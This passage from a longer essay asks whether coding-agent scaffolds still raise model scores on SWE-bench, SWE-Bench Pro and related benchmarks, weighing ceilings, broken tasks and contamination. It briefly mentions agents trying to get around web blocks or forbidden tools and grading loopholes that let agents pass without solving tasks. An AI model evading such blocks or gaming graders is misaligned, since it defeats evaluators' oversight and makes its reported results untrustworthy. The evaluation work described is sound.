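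Hardy and colleagues tested both kinds of ranking on the results of nine agent benchmarks. Their measure of reliability runs from 0 to 1 and, for a ranking of models, is

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{MT}^2}{n_T}+\dfrac{\sigma_{MS}^2}{n_S}+\dfrac{\sigma_{\varepsilon}^2}{n_T n_S}},$$

with $n_T$ tasks, $n_S$ scaffolds, and $\sigma_{MT}^2$ for the variance that arises because models find different tasks hard. Adding tasks shrinks every error term except $\sigma_{MS}^2/n_S$, which only more scaffolds can reduce. Rankings of fixed pairs had reliabilities between 0.935 and 0.994. Rankings of the models behind them ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, depending on the benchmark, and even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have improved them by less than 0.1. Most of these benchmarks had only two scaffolds, so the estimates are rough, but the formula itself explains why a 500-task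 benchmark run in one scaffold can rank agents very precisely and models much less so.

### What evaluators should report

Epoch AI recommends comparing models in one standardised scaffold, such as mini-SWE-agent, and using leading products, such as Claude Code, to find out what the best current AI can do. Adjusting the scaffold to each model would mix these two purposes, and the evaluator might end up tuning the scaffold to the test. The two lines on the AI Security Institute's chart follow the same division.

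A fixed scaffold is fair only in the sense that every model gets the same one. Devstral-2 would look far ahead of DeepSWE-preview if the fixed scaffold were nano-agent, but level with it if the scaffold were R2E-Gym. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider a fixed scaffold valid, but say its ranking holds only for that scaffold. As an alternative, they propose testing at least two models in at least two meaningfully different scaffolds, and reporting both variances, the interaction and the number of reversals. Hardy and colleagues also advise testing models in several scaffolds, and stating first whether the score is meant to describe the model or the whole agent.

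Evaluators should also report repeated runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that, with typical variation between runs, detecting a 5-point improvement on Verified takes two runs of each agent, a 2-point improvement takes nine, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. Few evaluators can pay for 36 runs, so it is usually best to treat a one-point difference between scaffolds as unknown. Liu and Han ask for at least one rerun with every reported scaffold difference.

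Whatever the method, readers need to know which scaffold produced a score. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, examined 254 SWE-bench submissions and found that a single model's results differed by up to 29.8 points between scaffolds, while the top thirty entries on Verified were within 8.8 points of one another. Zhang and colleagues propose that every submission include a card describing the scaffold under seven headings: execution limits, tools, context, scheduling, logging, verification and permissions. The card for their own full scaffold lists its 50-step limit and 32,000-token context, so readers can see that its 60.5% with Kimi K2.6 should not be compared with a score from a scaffold without those limits.

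## Have newer models taken over the scaffold's work?

Yang and colleagues gave SWE-agent a linter, a short file viewer and confirmation messages because the models of early 2024 needed them. If developers have since trained their models to work without this help, those parts should add little to a new model's score, and a plain loop should do about as well as an elaborate scaffold. The comparison needs tasks that the model often fails, because any two scaffolds will score alike if the model solves nearly everything in both.

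### What developers now train

In *Show HN* (2025), a post introducing a new leaderboard for mini-SWE-agent, SWE-bench's Princeton and Stanford team recalled the model faults that scaffold builders had worked around in 2024. Models would often rerun a command that had failed. They acted as if a command that printed nothing had never run, and they got the whitespace wrong in their edits, which breaks Python programs. SWE-agent's confirmation messages and linter dealt with some of these faults. The team wrote that by July 2025 much of this help was no longer necessary, because AI companies had spent a great deal of money on making their models good agents.

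The companies describe some of that training in their developer documentation. Anthropic publishes definitions of a bash tool and a text editor, with fixed names and parameters, and calls them "trained-in". It optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs that used exactly these definitions. Anthropic says that, as a result, Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job, and recovers better from errors.

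OpenAI trained its models on a different editing tool, `apply_patch`. *Codex Models in Third-Party Harnesses* (Vaughan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's advice to use its exact version because "the model has been trained to excel at this diff format". With Claude's editor, the model supplies a string to find and its replacement, in one file at a time. With `apply_patch`, a single patch can change, rename or delete several files, and the model marks the place of each change by quoting nearby lines. Neither format needs the line numbers that a standard patch requires. In 2023, only 43% of Claude 2's patches could be applied.

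Planning has also moved from the prompt into the model. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* still advised developers to prompt the model to plan. In September 2025, OpenAI (2025) told users of GPT-5-Codex, a model trained for coding, that many practices they once had to spell out were now built in, and that too much prompting could lower quality. It recommended a minimal prompt and only two tools, a terminal and `apply_patch`. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* tells developers to remove any request that the model announce a plan or report its progress, because such requests can make it stop before finishing the work.

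OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced the company's first model trained to work across several context windows through compaction, which compresses the history. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) adds that the training included real software tasks such as creating pull requests and reviewing code. A scaffold still has to manage the windows, but the model has been trained to resume work from a compressed history.

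The clearest example of a scaffold component that a newer model no longer needed comes from Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026). In an agent Anthropic built for long tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would wrap up its work too early as it neared the limit of its context window, so the developers made the scaffold clear the window periodically. Claude Opus 4.5, released two months after Sonnet 4.5, did not have this problem, and the resets became "dead weight". The article concludes that a scaffold encodes assumptions about what a model can't do, and that developers should test those assumptions again with each new model.

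These are all developers' claims about their own products, and none comes with scores for the same model before and after the training. But evaluators have started to act on the same assumption. In February 2026, SWE-rebench (2026), a benchmark that gathers new GitHub tasks every month, removed the demonstration from its prompt on the grounds that current models can plan and call tools correctly without one. It also dropped its 80-step limit, which it had used to stop models from getting stuck in loops. In the SWE-agent ablations, the demonstration had added 1.7 points.

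### From special commands to a bare shell

Anthropic removed much of the help from its own scaffold as early as October 2024. Its SWE-bench agent for the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a prompt and two tools, one for bash commands and one for viewing, creating and editing files. The team wanted to give the model as much control as possible. The prompt suggested an approach but didn't impose a sequence of steps, and a run lasted until the model ended it or filled its 200,000-token context window. The agent resolved 49% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, when the previous best was 45%.

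Although the scaffold was small, the team put a lot of work into it. They tested how models might misunderstand the tools and rewrote the descriptions to prevent it. Models sometimes got file paths wrong after changing folders, so the team made the tool accept only absolute paths, which are the same from any folder. They also tried several ways of specifying an edit and found string replacement the most reliable. The tool replaces the old string only if it occurs exactly once in the file, and otherwise returns an error so that the model can try again. This rule is much simpler than SWE-agent's linter but guards against some of the same mistakes.

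Anthropic also found that the new model corrected itself more often and tried several solutions, whereas older models had repeated the same mistake. But a better scaffold could still raise scores a lot in late 2024. Anthropic expected other developers to improve on its result quickly, and the best public entry with the same model soon reached 62.2%.

Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a third tool, for planning. In the appendix to its May 2025 announcement of Claude 4, Anthropic explains that it went back to the two tools for all Claude 4 models. Claude Sonnet 4's score of 72.7%, which the comparison of same-model gaps counted as a native-scaffold result, therefore comes from this small loop and not from the much larger Claude Code.

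Bloop, an outside company, reports the same finding in *Scoring 71% on SWE-bench Verified in half the steps*. Its agent did best on the benchmark after Bloop removed the custom tools, leaving Claude Sonnet 4 with just two that Anthropic had trained it to use. These results let us see how much difference the successive additions made for one model.

| Claude Sonnet 4 on SWE-bench Verified | Resolved |
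|---|---|
| Bash only, in mini-SWE-agent | 64.9% |
| Two tools, Bloop | 71% |
| Two tools, Anthropic | 72.7% |
| Two tools and several attempts, Anthropic | 80.2% |

Going from bash alone to the two tools raised the score by 6 to 8 points, though the prompts and step limits also differed. According to SWE-bench's post, most elaborate agents scored about 70% with this model. So by mid-2025 an agent with a shell and a well-fitted editor could match most of the elaborate ones in a single attempt.

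The gain in the last row came from choosing among several attempts, not from tools. For its "high compute" results, Anthropic sampled the attempts in parallel, discarded patches that broke the project's visible tests, and had a scoring model choose among the rest. This added 7.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 6.9 for Claude Opus 4, which rose from 72.5% to 79.4%. OpenAI's figure for the best score in August 2025, 74.9%, evidently leaves these runs out. Including them raises the best score to 80.2% and the frontier gap at that date from 7.3 points to 12.6. More of the narrowing therefore happened in the autumn of 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 raised the record for a minimal scaffold.

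A later ablation fits the same pattern. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's score changed very little when the Verdent coding agent was stripped of its advanced tools, leaving only bash, read, write and edit. Verdent's developers took this as a sign that the benchmark is insensitive to tools, since they saw clear improvements from the full set in real engineering work. The experiment can't show whether the model no longer needs the advanced tools or the tasks never required them.

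Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* compiles published results from February 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 76.0% of tasks in SWE-agent but 68.4% in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only bash. Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 78.2% in SWE-agent, 77.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 79.0% in OpenHands. Together with Verdent's result, this suggests that Sonnet 4.5 benefited from an editor but not from anything more elaborate, and that Opus 4.5 could do without the editor. The pattern is less clear for other developers' models. MiniMax-M2.1 and GLM-4.7 scored about 4 points higher in SWE-agent than in mini-SWE-agent. Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 0.5 points lower in SWE-agent than in mini-SWE-agent, although it was weaker than both of those models in SWE-agent.

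### Mini-SWE-agent and its leaderboard

Mini-SWE-agent reduces the scaffold's tools to bash alone. Its loop can be short because the model does everything else through ordinary Linux programs, searching with `grep` and `find` and editing with `sed`. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo scored 7.7 points lower when it had to edit files without SWE-agent's `edit` command.

The 100-line figure counts only the agent class. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, puts the full software at about 9,000 lines of Python. But most of what the model interacts with comes from the loop and the prompt.

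The SWE-bench team originally wanted to compare models, but the best entries on its main leaderboard had become a mixture of very different systems, so it created the bash-only leaderboard. When that leaderboard launched on 31 July 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 led with 65%, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 50–60%. The developers were surprised that such a simple agent did so well. Version 2 of the scaffold changed both the temperature setting and how models issue commands, and either change could affect comparisons over time. In version 1, SWE-bench ran models at temperature zero where possible, which makes their output as predictable as it can be. From version 2 on, it leaves the temperature at each model's default.

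Vals AI ran models in SWE-agent in August 2025 and later switched to mini-SWE-agent. Its SWE-bench leaderboard has the longest series of mini-SWE-agent scores, up to 1 September 2026.

| Model in mini-SWE-agent | Released | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 78.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 78.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Jul 2026 | 96.2% |
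| Claude Opus 5 | Jul 2026 | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Aug 2026 | 96.4% |

The best model's score rose 28 points in under a year, while the scaffold remained a loop with shell access. Even Qwen 3.8 27B, a small model with downloadable weights, reached 86.0%, more than the best agent of any kind in November 2025 (80.9%). Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models because it considers the test saturated.

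Some of this rise may come from models having seen the tasks in training. Even if the rest comes from better models, higher scores in a plain loop don't show whether those models still gain from a better scaffold. To find that out, an evaluator has to run the same model in both the plain loop and the better scaffold.

### METR's comparison

Readers had asked METR whether models would do far better in Claude Code and Codex, which their makers had put so much work into, than in the scaffolds METR usually uses. Those are ReAct and Triframe, which METR built and which has the model propose and rate several commands at each step. METR tested this in February 2026 on its own tasks, which it uses to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an agent completes half the time.

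METR describes Codex as a simple loop much like ReAct, with a more sophisticated file editor. Claude Code is also a loop, but its main agent can start sub-agents to search the code or plan. Both have much longer prompts than METR's scaffolds, with instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks, and each maker has optimised its scaffold for its own models. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with its earlier runs of Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

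It tested the differences with the bootstrap, a method that draws many new samples from the observed results and repeats the calculation on each. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, nearly an even split, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant, though the second leans towards Triframe.

METR checked whether the test had been unfair to the native scaffolds. It read the records of tasks on which those scaffolds had done much worse, found that the scoring program had rejected some correct answers over stray spaces or line breaks, and rescored them. It also quadrupled Claude Code's token budget, which hardly changed the estimate.

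The GPT-5 result needs careful interpretation because Triframe is not a minimal scaffold. In METR's preliminary measurements, GPT-5 did better in Triframe than in ReAct, which works much like Codex. The comparison could therefore mean that GPT-5 still gained a little from a scaffold that uses more computation on each decision.

METR had also tried Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025, and later with Claude Opus 4, without seeing major improvements over its own scaffolds. This complicates the first explanation, because if models had only recently taken over the scaffold's work, Claude Code should have helped the older model more. METR's results show no sign that it did, so native scaffolds may never have had a large lead on METR's tasks.

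### Native scaffolds and plain loops on coding tasks

Three other evaluators have run the same models in both a native scaffold and a simpler one. SWE-rebench used its standard agent, which resembles SWE-agent, and the other two used mini-SWE-agent.

| Model | Tasks | Evaluator's scaffold | Native scaffold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SWE-rebench, 57 tasks | 65.3% | 58.4% (Claude Code) | −6.9 |
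| GPT-5.4 | SWE-rebench, 57 tasks | 62.8% | 58.3% (Codex) | −4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Verified, 500 tasks | 88.6% | 85.8% (Claude Code) | −2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | Verified, 500 tasks | 82.6% | 76.4% (Codex) | −6.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | SWE-Serve, 53 tasks | 75.5% | 69.8% (Claude Code) | −5.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SWE-Serve, 53 tasks | 75.5% | 73.6% (Codex) | −1.9 |

The native scaffold scored lower in all six cases, by 4.7 points on average. Four of the six comparisons used tasks that the models failed about a quarter of the time or more, so scores near 100% can't explain why the native scaffold brought no gain.

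The last two rows come from *SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026), the hardest of these tests. Its 53 tasks are based on recent changes to SGLang, a program that runs language models for many users at once. The median human solution changes 553 lines in seven files, compared with an average of 33 lines in SWE-bench. Some hidden tests start a server with a real model and send requests to it. To keep agents from finding the solutions online, the team blocked the public web and checked the record of every run for attempts to get around the block.

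It then ran the two best models, both at their highest reasoning effort, three times each in mini-SWE-agent and three times each in their native scaffolds. All runs had a limit of 210 minutes per task, and only mini-SWE-agent also had a limit of 350 steps. With mini-SWE-agent, each model succeeded in 120 of 159 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 117 with Codex, and Claude Opus 5 in 111 with Claude Code. The native scaffolds were faster but cost more per task.

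DeepSWE is a benchmark of 113 long tasks in five programming languages. Williams and colleagues cite its developers as also finding no advantage for native scaffolds. All the scores on its leaderboard come from mini-SWE-agent, according to Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, the page where the company distributes the tasks. Two example commands on that page could be misread because they are labeled "via Claude Code" and "via Codex", but both start mini-SWE-agent.

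### Do these tests treat native scaffolds fairly?

Claude Code and Codex are designed for programmers who answer the agent's questions and correct it as it works, but a benchmark run has no such user. SWE-rebench found that native scaffolds may ask for clarification, wait for confirmation or reply with a conversational message, and that the run can then end without a patch. METR saw GPT-5 in Codex finish many runs with a short report that offered further help. The METR author expects that small changes, such as a prompt telling the agent not to give up early, would make the native scaffolds moderately better.

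Such failures could account for much of the difference. When SWE-rebench ran Claude Code on its November 2025 tasks, the agent timed out and failed one or two of 47 because it tried to use forbidden tools or asked for approval. That would lower its score by 2 to 4 points, and the average deficit in the table is 4.7 points. The results therefore show that a model working alone did not need a native scaffold, but not that native scaffolds make a model worse at programming.

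Claude Code may also not run only the model being tested. In the same November runs, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, carried out about 30% of the steps and Opus 4.5 did the rest. SWE-rebench suspected that this held back the score. On Verified, Claude Opus 4.8 may also have thought longer in mini-SWE-agent, where it took more than nine minutes per task, compared with a little over two in Claude Code, and cost about three times as much. Longer thinking in the plain loop can't explain the results on SWE-rebench, where Claude Code cost $4.91 per task and the standard agent cost $1.12.

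The samples are also small. On SWE-Serve, Codex and mini-SWE-agent differ by three attempts out of 159, equivalent to one task. Liu and Han calculated that 45 tasks give only an even chance of detecting a 13-point difference, and the chance is almost the same with the 53 tasks of SWE-Serve or the 57 of SWE-rebench. Neither benchmark alone could rule out that a native scaffold adds several points.

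The tests are more informative together than separately. If native scaffolds really added five points and each comparison had a standard error of five points, each comparison would show the native scaffold behind about 16% of the time. The two models in each experiment faced the same tasks, so it is safer to count three independent results than six. All three would show the native scaffold behind only 0.4% of the time. Native scaffolds are therefore unlikely to have a large hidden advantage in fully automatic runs, unless the problems with missing users affected all three experiments.

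There is some evidence that a model trained for one scaffold does worse in another. DeepSWE-preview, which its developers trained in R2E-Gym, did slightly better there than in the plain nano-agent. GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI's version of GPT-5.2 specialised for coding, scored lower than the general model in two scaffolds other than its own. Vals AI measured 72.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 75.8% for GPT-5.2 in mini-SWE-agent, and in SWE-rebench's agent the scores were 56.8% and 64.4%.

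The reason could be the unfamiliar tools, but GPT-5.2-Codex also did less work, using about 480,000 tokens per task in the Vals AI runs compared with 2.09 million for GPT-5.2. Separating these explanations would require running both models in Codex and in a plain loop with the same effort. METR ran GPT-5 in Codex instead of GPT-5-Codex so that it could compare the scaffold with Triframe directly. It thinks GPT-5-Codex could plausibly use Codex much better, but doubts that this would more than double the time horizon.

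Epoch AI has tried to reduce the problem in its own tests. Its simple loop for SWE-bench Verified gives every model a shell, an editor in Anthropic's style and a patch tool in OpenAI's, so models from both companies have a tool like the one they were trained with. This makes the comparison fairer, but the scaffold is no longer quite minimal, and models from other developers may not have been trained with either tool.

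### What a plain loop still leaves out

These tests compare a plain loop with a product that makes one attempt. The best agents on the UK AI Security Institute's chart may have done more than make one attempt, and a model can't learn to do everything that such systems do. In May 2025, making several attempts and using a selector to choose among them still added about 7 points for the Claude 4 models, on top of a scaffold that Anthropic had already simplified.

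In 2026 there was still room for such gains, at least for models below the very top. On SWE-Serve, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 55% of the tasks in an average run but 74% in at least one of three runs, so a perfect selector would have gained 19 points from three attempts in the same minimal scaffold. GPT-5.6 Luna, at one step below its highest effort, also averaged 55% but solved only 64% at least once, a possible gain of 9 points. Claude Opus 5 solved 70% of the tasks in all three runs, close to its average of 75%, which leaves less to gain from picking the best attempt.

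Better models can also gain more from a scaffold's features. Anthropic's article on scaffold design reports examples from BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. Letting Claude Opus 4.6 write code to filter its tools' output, instead of reading all of it, raised its accuracy from 45.3% to 61.6%. With compaction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however large its compaction budget was, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% in the same set-up. If software tasks grow long enough to need such features, stronger models could widen the gap again.

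## Does the benchmark's ceiling hide a remaining gap?

Even if scaffolds helped new models as much as old ones, the two lines on the AI Security Institute's chart would converge once both came close to the highest score any system can reach. Claude Opus 5 solves 97% of Verified in a plain loop, so a scaffold can add at most 3 points to its score. A benchmark is saturated when its best scores are so near the top that differences no longer show.

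### A constant benefit in log-odds

As in the comparison of the two grids, log-odds can correct for a ceiling. For a resolved rate $R$, which has odds of $R/(1-R)$, they are

$$\ell(R)=\ln\frac{R}{1-R}.$$

A resolved rate of 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. A rate of 90% has odds of 9 and log-odds of about 2.2.

A scaffold that lifts a model from 50% to 70% raises the odds from 1 to 2.33, a gain of 0.85 in log-odds. If it multiplies a better model's odds by the same factor, a model at 90% goes from odds of 9 to odds of 21, or 95.5%. The gap falls from 20 points to 5.5 although the gain in log-odds is the same. Point gains also shrink at the bottom of the scale, where the same scaffold would lift a model from 5% to only 10.9%.

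The calculation assumes that a scaffold multiplies every model's odds by one factor, as Ge and colleagues' formula did with good results.

### Old and new models compared

Guo and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 52.8% of Verified in mini-SWE-agent and 63.2% in "SWE-agent + tools". The difference is 0.43 in log-odds. Newer models near the ceiling can be compared using the three that Dan and colleagues ran in several scaffolds on SWE-Bench Pro V2.

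| Model on Pro V2 | mini-SWE-agent | Best other scaffold | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds | Tasks gained, of 642 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% (Pi) | 0.9 | 0.27 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 97.7% (OpenCode) | 0.2 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 91.6% (OpenCode) | 1.7 | 0.20 | 11 |

With a benefit of 0.43, the three models would have gained about 36 tasks in total, but they gained only 18. The ceiling therefore explains much of the drop from 10 points to one or two, but the benefit also seems to have halved.

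The evidence for that second conclusion is weak. None of the three gaps is statistically significant. Their average, weighted by precision, is 0.20, with a standard error of about 0.11. The difference between that average and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.43 is about one and a half times its standard error, and chance alone would produce a difference that large roughly one time in seven.

Tools for finding the right place in the code may also help less on Pro because its more detailed instructions already point to that place. If so, an old model would benefit less from them on Pro too.

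Dan and colleagues also selected a Hard split of 51 tasks that at least two of five model families had failed. The ceiling matters less there, especially for Inkling, which solved 29 of the tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 32 in OpenCode. GLM-5.3 went from 43 to 44, and Kimi K3 solved 45 in both its minimal and its best scaffold. Together the three models gained four tasks, whereas a benefit of 0.43 would have added nine or ten. This agrees with the full set, but that set includes the Hard tasks, and a handful of tasks is weak evidence.

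### Why the ceiling on Verified may be below 100%

Log-odds are calculated as if a perfect system would score 100%, but the maximum on Verified may be lower because some tests reject correct work. In February 2026, OpenAI explained why it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, citing an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

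The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that accept only one way of writing the fix. In a Pylint task (pylint-dev__pylint-4551), the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct patch that uses a different name fails as soon as the tests load. In another 18.8%, the tests check behaviour not described in the issue. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

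If all the flawed tasks were impossible, 82 of the 500 tasks would be out of reach and the ceiling would be 83.6%. The best agent of November 2025 scored 80.9%, almost at that limit. The odds then have to count only attainable tasks. With a ceiling $C$, the log-odds become

$$\ell_C(R)=\ln\frac{R}{C-R}.$$

The next table applies this to the gaps on Verified between mini-SWE-agent and the developer's native scaffold (63.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet) when both run the same model. The middle ceiling of 90% allows for tasks that are flawed but still solvable.

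| Model | Released | Gap in points | Log-odds, ceiling 100% | Log-odds, ceiling 90% | Log-odds, ceiling 83.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 10.9 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 7.8 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 2.0 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4.1 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.98 |

If the benchmark's ceiling is 100%, the scaffold's benefit for Anthropic's models falls by almost half during 2025. If the ceiling is 90%, the benefit falls by about a fifth, and if it is 83.6%, the benefit rises. The trend in the same-model gap therefore depends on the ceiling, which nobody has measured precisely.

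The frontier gap shrank from 28.0 points at the end of 2024 to 4.1 in November 2025. In log-odds, it fell from 1.15 to 0.25 with a ceiling of 100%, and from 1.43 to 0.98 with a ceiling of 83.6%. If the scaffold's benefit had stayed at 1.15 log-odds with the 100% ceiling, the gap in November 2025 would have been about 14.5 points. Some of the narrowing is therefore real under either ceiling, although the minimal scaffold changed between the two dates, which makes the narrowing look larger than it is.

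Later results are evidence against the lowest estimate of the ceiling. By the summer of 2026, several models had passed 96% on Verified in a plain loop, so most of the flawed tasks were not strictly impossible. GPT-5.2 had already solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. But a model can pass a test for an unstated function name only by guessing or remembering the name, so the ceiling is still low for a model that does neither.

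### The repair of SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI dropped Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and an audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

An automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. OpenAI then had AI agents investigate each task, with a researcher making the final judgment, and separately had five engineers review each one. The agent-assisted review counted 200 broken tasks and the engineers counted 249. The faults were overly strict tests, requirements missing from the instructions, misleading instructions, and tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. Weak tests raise scores and the other faults lower them, so the benchmark's ceiling can't be calculated directly from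 the share of broken tasks.

Dan and colleagues made V2 by repairing 391 of the benchmark's 731 tasks and discarding 89. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours judging the tasks that two audits had flagged. When an engineer corrected an instruction, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the human fix, wrote a solution from the new text. They kept the correction only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

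The largest group of defects, affecting 247 tasks, was in the grading program or the test environment. Another 141 tasks had tests for something the instructions never stated. In one of these, from a security scanner called vuls, the agent has to list the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, agents reported the folder name `Sample.app`, but the hidden test required `Sample`. No set-up had solved the task before the engineers added an instruction to remove the extension. Afterwards, all five systems tested on it did.

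The repaired grading also removed several ways for agents to pass without solving the task. On the 642 tasks that remain, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code resolves 99.4%, failing four, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 resolves 99.1%. At least one system solves each task, so the ceiling on V2 is 100% and the log-odds there need no correction. But V2 is saturated. The two systems' 95% intervals overlap almost completely, and four failures leave no room to show what a better scaffold would add.

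Scaffolds can still differ widely on a benchmark whose top scores are saturated. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can rerun the code behind published research and get the same results. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that its leading agents had become statistically indistinguishable, with the best at 100%. Yet GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in Codex and 51.3% in a scaffold called CORE-Agent. A saturated benchmark can therefore show that a scaffold suits a model badly, but it cannot be used to rank the good scaffolds.

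### Scores in the middle of the range

Benchmarks on which models solve about half the tasks avoid the ceiling problem. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, compared Codex with Terminus-2, a command-line-only scaffold, on the original Pro tasks. It hid the projects' version history and blocked GitHub so that agents could not look up the fixes.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
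|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 | 0.60 |

The strongest model gained little even though it had half the benchmark left to solve. The two small models gained at least as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had on Verified a year earlier. If the broken tasks cap Pro scores at 70%, GPT-5.4's gain rises to 0.32, still well below the small models' gains. So the ceiling cannot be the only reason the gap is small for leading models.

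Very low scores can also hide a gap. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), which tests agents on recent crashes in an operating system's kernel, reports that mini-SWE-agent, SWE-agent and OpenHands performed similarly with Gemini 3 Pro, all at about 15% on one of its two measures of success. A benefit of 0.43 would have raised 15% to about 21%, a difference that is modest in points but large in the number of crashes fixed. The three scaffolds ranked differently on the two measures, so none had a clear lead.

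### Could contamination favour the plain loop?

Contamination means that a model's training data contained the benchmark's tasks or their solutions. Every project in SWE-bench is public and popular, so this is hard to avoid. To look for it, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each Verified task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. All three could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the issue for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given nothing but the number of a Django task, returned the new pattern for valid usernames and the exact lines that had changed. (Django is a Python framework for building websites.)

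Contamination raises scores in any scaffold, but it could raise them more in a plain loop. Much of the help an elaborate scaffold gives is in finding the faulty code. A model that has memorized where the code is doesn't need that help and can open the right file with one shell command. Since this would happen only on familiar projects, the gap would narrow on SWE-bench but not on a programmer's own code.

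*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an experiment by Liang and colleagues in which models recalled the paths of the relevant files up to 76% of the time on Verified, compared with up to 53% for files from outside the benchmark.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested how much such familiarity helps. They disguised the projects in Verified by rewording the issues, renaming files, classes and functions, reordering definitions within files, and rewriting the code near the bug, all without changing what the code does. The class `QuerySet`, for instance, might become `LedgerSuite`. A translator between the agent and the real project turned the new names back into the old ones whenever the agent ran a command.

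The scores of four models running in mini-SWE-agent fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Chen and colleagues tested each change separately on three models. Renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2.0. The agents also took more steps. In the two models analysed in detail, over 80% of the extra steps went into moving around the project, searching, reading and trying things out. On one Django task, an agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the disguised ones to produce the same patch.

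Part of the loss could come from worse names instead of lost memory, since `LedgerSuite` is a misleading name for a set of database queries. To check, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks that date from after its release, so it could not have memorised the fixes. It solved 17.27% both with and without the disguise. If the disguise had lowered its log-odds of success as much as on Verified, it would have solved about six fewer tasks. This supports the memory explanation, though six tasks is a small difference to rely on.

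No published study appears to have compared a richer scaffold with the plain loop on the same disguised tasks. If memory replaces search tools, disguising the tasks should lower the richer scaffold's score less than the plain loop's.

*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It counts a task as contaminated for a given model if the model's training data probably included the project and the human fix was still in the code at the training cutoff. For the Claude 4 models, 174 of the 500 Verified tasks are probably clean. Six of the ten best leaderboard entries used Claude Sonnet 4 in different scaffolds, and their scores were 7.3% to 11.8% lower, in relative terms, on the clean tasks. The difference between the smallest and largest drops is about six tasks, so contamination seems to have helped these scaffolds about equally. But none of them was a bash-only loop, and the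 clean tasks may be harder or easier than the rest for other reasons.

Two more findings by Wu and colleagues weigh against the idea that contamination closed the gap. First, the effect was smaller for newer models, falling from 42.5% for GPT-4 to 5.2% for the best entry of 2025. Second, remembering a fix did not always remove the need to search for the bug. Wu and colleagues examined 30 tasks that all ten top entries failed even though the fix was probably in the training data. In 16 of them, the agents looked in the wrong place, so the remembered fix didn't help. In one Django task, an agent edited a function in the database code when the fix was a single line in the time zone module. A scaffold with better search might help a contaminated model more in such cases, which would widen the gap.

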